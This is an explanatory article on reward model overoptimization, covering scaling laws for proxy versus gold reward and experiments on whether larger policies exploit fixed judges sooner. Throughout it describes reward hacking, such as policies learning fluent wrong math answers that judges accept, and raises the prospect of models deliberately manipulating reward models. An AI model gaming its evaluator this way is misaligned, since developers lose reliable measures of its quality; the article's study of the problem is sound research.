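# Overoptimization when policies are more capable than their reward models

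## What does it mean for a policy to be more capable than its reward model?

Overoptimization is a training failure in which a language model's score on some measure of quality keeps rising while the quality itself stalls or falls. Developers rarely have a formula for a good answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model (the "policy") until its answers score well. Because the reward model makes errors, some of the answers it scores highly are bad, and training makes those more common too. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

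Reward models are often smaller than the policies they score, or learn from people or models with less knowledge than the policy. A strong policy seems likely to exploit such a reward model more than a weak policy would, but "more capable" and "exploits more" have different meanings in different experiments.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

The standard recipe appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to learn from. The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

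The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns these numbers into predictions. As Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set it out, the probability that response y⁺ wins against response y⁻ is

σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss is the average of −log of that probability over all pairs, with y⁺ as the response the labeler preferred. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1. The predicted probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores back toward the labeler's order.

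The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, so we can't compare the raw scores of two reward models without first putting them on a common scale. The labels are also noisy, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Optimizing the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most early work uses the PPO algorithm. Many recent experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

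*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, gives the usual form of the reward:

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before optimization. The logarithm compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same answer. Its average over π's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far π has moved from π_ref. At zero, the two distributions are identical. At 1 nat, π assigns its answers, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that π_ref does. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

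Best-of-n leaves the weights alone. One samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too produces a new distribution over answers, and its divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. This rank is uniform for a single sample and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n samples. The divergence is the average of the log of that density, log n + (n − 1) log u, over best-of-n answers. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples.

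*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is improbable and n is small enough that the same answer seldom turns up twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is probably accurate for essays but may be far off for one-word answers.

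*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result. Comparing two policies at equal KL therefore makes sense only when the same method optimized both.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains an early demonstration of overoptimization with human raters. The researchers optimized policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

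The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the score that stands for true quality. The proxy–gold gap is how far the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward. Gao and colleagues put the two on a common scale by shifting each reward model so that the starting policy averages zero, and rescaling the proxy to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out comparisons. Without a step like this, the gap can be misleading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole score curve by a constant, so growth in the gap is better evidence of exploitation than its size at any one moment.

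Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback that an overoptimized policy does improve at the proxy, even on held-out prompts. But improving at the proxy no longer brings the policy closer to the goal.

### More parameters, more skill, or better than the labelers

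In the simplest sense, a policy is more capable than its reward model if it has more parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all sizes, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters and was about 29 times as large as its reward model. The smaller reward model saved computation, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

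Parameter count is a loose guide to how well a reward model judges responses. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback from ordinary user conversations, and they beat 70-billion-parameter ones on standard benchmarks. Size still helps when the training recipe is fixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that larger reward models score better, and that the base model and training data also have sizeable effects.

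A second comparison is between how well the policy and the judge do the task themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge got 66.7% of the validation set right when it solved the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the more capable of the two changed from the judge to the policy during a single training run. The Google DeepMind team chose this setup because it is natural to use the last generation's model to judge the next one during development.

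Solving a problem and judging a solution are different skills. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. A judge might therefore catch a policy's mistakes even if it is worse at solving the problems. Its accuracy also depends on which policy it is judging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers and found that the same verifier has more trouble detecting the errors of strong solvers than those of weak ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models and found that better solvers are usually more accurate verifiers but are also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family.

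*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measures the capability gap between judge and policy as logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and accuracy is the share of problems the policy solves. An AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33 give a gap of 2.40, and larger values mean the judge is further ahead. The measure can rank pairings, but because it subtracts a solving skill from a judging skill, a gap of zero does not mean that judge and policy are equally capable. Parameter counts can also differ much more than solving skill. In one of the paper's pairings, the judge has 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy but solves 58.5% of the test problems, against the policy's 61%.

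Finally, a policy can be more capable than whoever labeled the comparisons used to train its reward model. Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy would be smaller than these reward models but could still be more capable than the models that labeled their data. A reward model does not necessarily inherit all of its labelers' weaknesses. In these experiments, it often outperformed its teacher on the kind of data it was trained on, though this advantage did not carry over reliably to other preference datasets.

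Most experiments vary parameter count, because that only requires choosing another model from the same family. These experiments are evidence about skill only to the extent that someone also measured skill.

### What "exploits more" can mean

A policy can be more capable in the sense that it starts fooling its reward model earlier in training. Wang computes a "fooled fraction", the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, rescaled so that the judge's initial error rate counts as zero. Onset is the first step at which this fraction stays above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 for two consecutive windows of training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks families of wrong answers separately and defines onset as a rise of 0.05 over the starting rate at two consecutive evaluations. The difference in onset between policies can depend on the threshold. Under Wang's strongest main judge, the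 larger policy crossed 0.5 after about 90 steps and the smaller one after an estimated 192, but they crossed 0.3 at steps 45 and 49.

Depth is how bad exploitation is once it levels off. Wang averages the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards built from checklists of criteria. It instead measures the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejects. This share reflects what the policy is currently learning and excludes credits the judge already gave.

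The remaining candidates are a lower peak in the gold reward, a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at equal KL, and a smaller gain over the starting policy. An invented example shows how the five can conflict. Two policies train against the same judge until each has moved 20 nats from its starting point. The gold score is the percentage of answers that are good, and the proxy score is the percentage that the judge accepts. By the end of training, the judge accepts every good answer and some bad ones.

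| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score before training | 40 | 60 |
| Onset of exploitation (step) | 200 | 100 |
| Highest gold score | 55 | 68 |
| Gold score at the end | 50 | 64 |
| Proxy score at the end | 70 | 84 |
| Proxy–gold gap at the end | 20 | 20 |
| Share of bad answers accepted at the end | 40% | 56% |
| Gain over the starting policy | 10 | 4 |

The strong policy exploits the judge sooner and more deeply than the weak one. The proxy–gold gap is 20 points for both, but the strong policy gives fewer bad answers, so this undeserved credit covers a larger share of them. The strong policy also gains less than half as much from training, partly because it began with 40 points left to win, while the weak policy had 60. It is still the better choice for a user because it gives better answers at the start, at the peak and at the end.

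In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies of several sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, and that of the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, but the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of any size. The larger policy therefore exploited the judge more if we measure exploitation by how early the gold rating peaks, but not if we measure it by the quality of the answers.

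### Why experiments use a model in place of people

All of these measures need a gold reward, which is expensive to collect from people. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons alone for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Plotting gold reward against KL requires new human judgments at many points in many training runs, and the differences to detect are often small.

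Gao and colleagues avoid this cost with a synthetic design in which a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters replaces the human. The gold model scores 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labeled as preferred. They train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimize a policy against one of the proxies, and score the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Querying the gold model is cheap, so they can keep tracking its scores for as much optimization as they like.

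Later experiments use different stand-ins. Wang and Kenton's team each used a program to check the final answers to mathematics problems. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies, whose agreement with human graders was within the range of the graders' agreement with each other. According to Lambert, Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained two preference models of equal size, one to optimize the policy against and one to test it.

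A learned gold judge can have blind spots, and a policy may exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and also fooled the gold judge. In one of the creative-writing runs that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the policy's top-rated outputs opened with the same line, and the gold judge's high ratings did not reveal this repetition. A falling gold curve is therefore stronger evidence of harm than a flat or rising curve is of safety.

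The synthetic design also removes errors that arise when labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with real labels, for instance when a labeler picks a response that only appears to do what they intended. In the synthetic setting, the labeler's score defines quality, so the labeler cannot be wrong. A policy there can have more parameters or more skill than its proxy, but it cannot assess quality more accurately than the source of the labels. Testing a policy that can do so requires a gold standard that is independent of the labelers.

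## What did the first scaling laws find about reward model size and policy size?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a result from quantities such as model size or the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues published the first such laws for overoptimization in 2022, using the synthetic design in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labelers. The laws predict the gold reward from how far optimization has moved the policy, with coefficients that depend on the size of the reward model. In a small test of policy size, a policy with five times as many parameters gained less from optimization but exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller policy did.

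### The experimental setup

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Before any optimization, it learned to imitate the human-written answers collected for InstructGPT. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons and kept the other 10,000 to measure how well each proxy predicted the gold model's choices. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than guessing.

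Unlike human labels, the gold model's labels were consistent. The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n. Their main PPO runs had no KL penalty and mostly used default settings.

Measuring best-of-n directly takes many samples, because a single trial at n = 1,000 requires generating 1,000 answers and selects only one. Gao and colleagues used an estimate that needs fewer samples, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. The method draws one pool of answers, ranks them by proxy score, and calculates how often each answer would rank highest across all possible subsets of n answers. For example, a pool of four answers contains six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer ranks highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. If their gold scores are g₁ to g₄, the estimated gold reward for best-of-2 is (3g₁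 + 2g₂ + g₃)/6. The same pool gives an estimate for every n up to the size of the pool.

One of the prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy and n = 10, the selected answer was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the selected answer was about the swirling air of a tornado, and it had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored potholes above the correct answer, so even the gold reward is an imperfect measure of correctness here. Scores on a single question vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions form smooth curves.

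### Formulas for the gold reward

The formulas measure distance as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This choice follows *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022), which found that the reward rose roughly linearly with √KL and suggested why. If training changes the policy by a small amount ε, the reward changes in proportion to ε, because nobody has optimized the starting policy for this reward and it is unlikely to sit at a maximum. The KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and can't be negative, so it has no term proportional to ε and grows as ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, as long as the change in the policy is small.

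Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows this line at first and then bends downward. For best-of-n, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the average gold reward relative to the starting policy, in units of the standard deviation of gold scores. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains.

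The peak of each curve follows from setting its slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d\* = α/(2β), with R\* = α²/(4β).

(A graph caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

log d\* = α/β − 1, with R\* = d\*(α − β log d\*) = βd\*.

Past the peak, the gold reward falls back to its starting level and then below it. Best-of-n loses all its gains at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL. Reinforcement learning loses its gains at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

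An example with invented coefficients for best-of-n illustrates the effect of β. Two reward models both have α = 1, but one has β = 0.2 and the other has β = 0.1.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak, d\* | 2.5 | 5 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Gold reward at the peak, R\* | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Samples needed to reach the peak | about 1,400 | about 200 billion |
| Gold reward at 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 1.875 |
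| Gold reward at 25 nats | 0 | 2.5 |

Halving β doubles the highest achievable gold reward and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. At 25 nats, the gold reward is at its peak with the better reward model but has fallen back to its starting value with the worse one. Reaching 25 nats with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, which nobody can draw, so an experimenter using the better reward model would only see the gold reward rise. A rising best-of-n curve can therefore mean that the search was too weak to find the reward model's errors.

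Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI researchers typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach that distance.

### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It then predicted the new gold scores well when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The distance d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was more modest than the sixtyfold increase in n might imply.

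The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say they chose its form after seeing all the data. They then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the prediction against the rest. The formula also can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which added a third coefficient. The best fits used small powers, which give almost the same curve as the logarithm.

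Later work found that the formula also describes other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The two shapes are hard to tell apart near the peak, but the quadratic falls faster at large distances, so predictions far beyond the data depend heavily on which one is correct.

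The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. It grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n curves poorly, and extrapolations for both methods were too low at large KL. The formulas therefore predict the policy's gold reward better than they predict the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The two optimization methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than against KL. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. The amount of KL each method uses is therefore a poor measure of how badly it exploits the reward model.

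### Larger reward models

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave better gold scores. For both optimization methods, β fell as the reward model grew. α also changed with size for best-of-n, but a single value fitted every reward model for reinforcement learning. The coefficients that changed did so smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

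A constant α means that, at a given distance, small and large reward models are about equally useful early in reinforcement learning, and the difference appears later. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the formula puts the peak at 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20.1 nats and raises its gold reward to 1.79. Reducing β by a fifth therefore nearly triples the amount of optimization possible before the gold reward starts to fall, but raises the maximum gold reward by only about a third.

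Gao and colleagues' clearest findings are that, for a given policy, a smaller reward model fails sooner and allows less improvement before it fails. This directly supports the worry about weak reward models, but it doesn't settle whether they fail because they have fewer parameters or because they are less accurate. Gao and colleagues suspected that any two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of parameters and data had produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this when they plotted the gold reward at n = 1,000 against held-out loss.

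The synthetic design probably makes the larger reward models look better than they would with human labels. Gao and colleagues note that the design gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A likely reason is that a 3-billion-parameter proxy can reproduce many of the errors of a 6-billion-parameter gold model from the same family. The policy can exploit these shared errors without lowering the gold reward.

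### How much preference data a reward model needs

More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. With more data than that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the small datasets had simply provided too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2 (about 0.693). One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as those four passes but lowered the loss to 0.655. The extra passes didn't change the gold score, so the reward models needed new comparisons, not just more training.

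Larger reward models didn't need substantially less data than smaller ones to get past the threshold. The researchers say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup. The figure of 2,000 is also specific to labels without noise, and a reward model trained on human labels would probably need more comparisons to pass the threshold.

The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size, and the paper gives no scaling law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed one, in which the best achievable gold reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

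### The effect of a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty makes the policy slow down and settle at some distance from its starting point instead of continuing to move away. The gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so an unpenalized run stopped at 10 nats would have the same gold reward as a penalized run that settled there. Like early stopping, the penalty could keep the policy from going too far, but it didn't raise the highest gold reward the policy could reach.

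At the same KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty achieved a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. Developers who tracked only the proxy reward would have concluded that the penalty made training more efficient. Because of this larger gap, the team set the penalty to zero in all of the other experiments.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that penalized and early-stopped runs must produce different policies that happen to receive equal scores from the gold model. Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation, but guessed that one factor might be the many extra steps a penalized run takes to reach the same KL, which may give it more opportunity to exploit the proxy.

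The researchers were also less confident in this result than in the others. They based the comparison with early stopping on the overlap of the gold curves, and the effect appeared in other environments but not under some other hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). PPO also complicates the result because it limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, for reasons the researchers didn't know.

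### Larger policies

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times as large as the 12-million-parameter reward model they were optimized against. They then repeated the reinforcement learning comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller policy was less than half the size of this reward model, and the larger policy was twice its size.

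The larger and smaller policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same proxy–gold gap. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, with its gold reward peaking at a lower KL, much as happens with a smaller reward model. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak, most visibly with best-of-n. The results with the 3-billion-parameter reward model were similar.

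After the same number of training steps against the 12-million-parameter reward model, the larger policy had a lower KL than the smaller one. Since the two peaked at nearly the same KL, the larger policy didn't reach its peak in fewer steps.

In both formulas, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β. If two policies peak at the same distance but one gains 30% less, both of its coefficients must be 30% smaller. Its gold curve rises less before the peak and falls more slowly after it. A larger policy therefore has a different effect from a smaller reward model, which raises β and brings the peak closer.

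Whether the two policies "overoptimize equally" depends on whether the gap between proxy and gold reward is measured in absolute terms or as a share of the proxy gain. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the gap at the peak is 0.5 for both policies, and that the smaller one gains 1.0 in gold reward while the larger gains 0.6. Their proxy rewards have then risen by 1.5 and 1.1, so about 67% of the smaller policy's apparent improvement is real, compared with 55% of the larger policy's. The reward model overstates both gains by the same amount, but a developer who trusts it would overestimate the larger policy's improvement by a larger proportion.

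#### Why policy size might not matter

The researchers' tentative explanation draws on Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Korbak and colleagues showed that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The optimized policy is the reference policy with its answers reweighted by their reward. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores 1 point higher, then at λ = 0.5 the optimized policy gives the better-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times the probability of the other. This has the form of Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

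On this view, policy size affects the outcome only through the prior. Both policies had learned to imitate the same human-written answers, and the larger one may simply have imitated them more accurately. Training would then use the same reward model to reweight two similar sets of answers, so we'd expect it to exploit the same errors to a similar degree.

As a simple case, suppose the reward model's scores for the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The reweighting raises the average score by s²/λ and uses s²/(2λ²) nats of KL, so the gain in proxy reward is s√(2KL). Policy size doesn't appear in this expression, so it can matter only by changing s, or by changing which answers get high scores and how good those answers are.

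The Anthropic experiments from earlier in 2022 are consistent with this finding. The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. The reward curves were roughly parallel when plotted against √KL, so the larger policies mostly started with higher scores and then improved at a similar rate. But these curves show reward model scores, not an independent measure of quality, and some of the smaller policies were unstable in training.

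The explanation has two weak points. First, Korbak and colleagues' result applies to training with a KL penalty, but the policy-size runs had none. Without a penalty, the ideal policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, whatever its prior was. Second, Gao and colleagues connect the two cases through their finding that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping. They trusted this finding the least of their results, and it held for the gold reward but not for the proxy reward.

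The argument also assumes that a larger policy writes similar kinds of answers to a smaller one. This is plausible for two GPT-3 models that imitate the same demonstrations, but less so if the larger policy has abilities that the smaller one lacks, such as writing a long and convincing argument for a false conclusion. The reward model would then be scoring answers that the smaller policy rarely produces, and its errors on those answers could be worse.

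#### What the experiment leaves open

Gao and colleagues called their evidence on policy size "very preliminary". They compared only two sizes, which is enough to rule out a dramatic effect in this setting, but they could easily have missed a trend across many sizes. They also don't specify whether the reward models were trained on answers from the policy they would score. This could matter because a reward model may make more errors on answers unlike those in its training data. Later experiments, including those of Wang and Raychev and colleagues, compare policy sizes under other judges, with mixed results.

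The larger policy also had only as many parameters as the gold model, and both came from the same generation of models, so the experiment did not test policies that know more than their labelers.

The researchers do not think that any of these models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they distinguish from the other ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong. They expect that more capable systems may one day be able to do it, and they advise caution in extrapolating from the results because the laws may break down once models can.

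## Do larger language-model policies exploit a fixed judge sooner or further?

Since Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, several groups have trained policies of different sizes against the same fixed judge. Their results don't consistently show that larger policies exploit the judge further. In one experiment, larger policies reached their best quality much earlier in training and then declined, but only with one of the two kinds of judge. Judge quality had a more consistent effect than policy size.

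### Two policies and eight math judges

The closest test comes from Wang's experiments, which trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Both policies first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, after which the smaller one solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger one 61%.

Both policies trained against three Qwen2.5 judges, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama judge with 3 billion. The smaller policy also trained against a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 judges with 1 and 7 billion. The larger policy also trained against a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters. Each of the 12 pairings of policy and judge had two to four training runs.

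The judge receives the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and classifies the final answer as correct or incorrect. The reward is based on the probability the judge assigns to "Yes" relative to "No". Wang calibrated this relative probability on answers the policies generated before training. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps, and the judge stayed fixed throughout.

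To count how often a policy fools its judge, Wang set a passing score for each pairing such that 80% of the policy's correct answers passed before training. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 26.5% of wrong answers also passed at that point. In steps 101 to 150, about 86% did. The fooled fraction is then

(0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81,

which means that training covered 81% of the distance between the judge's initial error rate and accepting every wrong answer. The average over those steps is the plateau, Wang's measure of depth.

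The wrong answers that fooled the judge were usually fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1. Wang examined 220 of these answers and found that 127 had set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip.

The results for the four judges that scored both policies are:

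| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Onset (step, threshold 0.3) | Plateau | Held-out accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% | 98% | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 36% | 78% | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
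| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 45% | 91% | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 54% | 91% | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |

The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, began exploiting the judge later than the smaller policy did under three of the four judges. The difference is clearest with the two 3-billion-parameter judges, where the larger policy took 1.3 times as long to start (Qwen) and 1.8 times as long (Llama), although its Llama figure is based on only two runs.

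Wang preregistered a rule for deciding whether policy size matters, based on when runs crossed a fooled fraction of 0.5. This rule led to a different conclusion, that policy size matters only under the strongest judge, which the larger policy fooled 2.1 times sooner. Wang doesn't accept this conclusion because runs under this judge plateau just below 0.5, so small fluctuations decide whether a run ever crosses it. Three of the smaller policy's four runs never did. The two policies crossed 0.3, which Wang had also preregistered as a threshold, at about the same step and KL divergence. The small difference between their plateaus under this judge disappears after adjusting for correct answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong.

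The larger policy didn't exploit the judges further either. Its plateau was clearly lower under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and similar under the other three. The pattern under the Qwen judges was almost the same on 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, so it doesn't seem to result from the two policies failing on different problems.

The larger policy did have one advantage in fooling judges. Before any reinforcement learning, every judge accepted more of its wrong answers than of the smaller policy's, a difference that the fooled fraction subtracts. This fits *Variation in Verification*, which found that verifiers have more trouble with strong solvers' errors. So a more capable policy may start with more convincing mistakes but not learn any faster how to make them more convincing.

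#### The proxy–gold gap

Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap between the share of held-out answers accepted and the share that were correct grew more for the smaller policy. Over 150 steps, it rose from 24 to 66 percentage points for the smaller policy and from 8 to 31 for the larger one. The gap also grew more for the smaller policy under the weaker Qwen judge and the Llama judge, and by almost the same amount for both policies under the strongest judge.

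Part of the reason is arithmetic. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap as

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m,

where a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a. It is at most 67 points for a policy that is right 33% of the time, and at most 39 points for one that is right 61% of the time. A more accurate policy can fool its judge on every single mistake and still have a smaller gap, because it makes fewer mistakes.

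Zhou's own experiments suggest that accuracy matters more here than size. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from their own judgments of their GSM8K answers, so larger policies also had larger judges. When the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, their accuracy was 18% to 42%, and the gap reached 53 to 64 points across the range of sizes. When they could reason, their accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

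#### Accuracy barely improved

In Wang's experiments, the judges' acceptance rates rose, but accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. True quality therefore had no clear peak, so we can't determine from these results whether larger policies reach one sooner.

The lack of improvement was partly a limitation of the training recipe. When Wang rewarded the policies for answers that were actually correct, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points and the smaller one's by only 2.2, which could be chance. The judges probably caused the larger policy's failure to improve, but the smaller policy may not have improved much in 150 steps under any reward.

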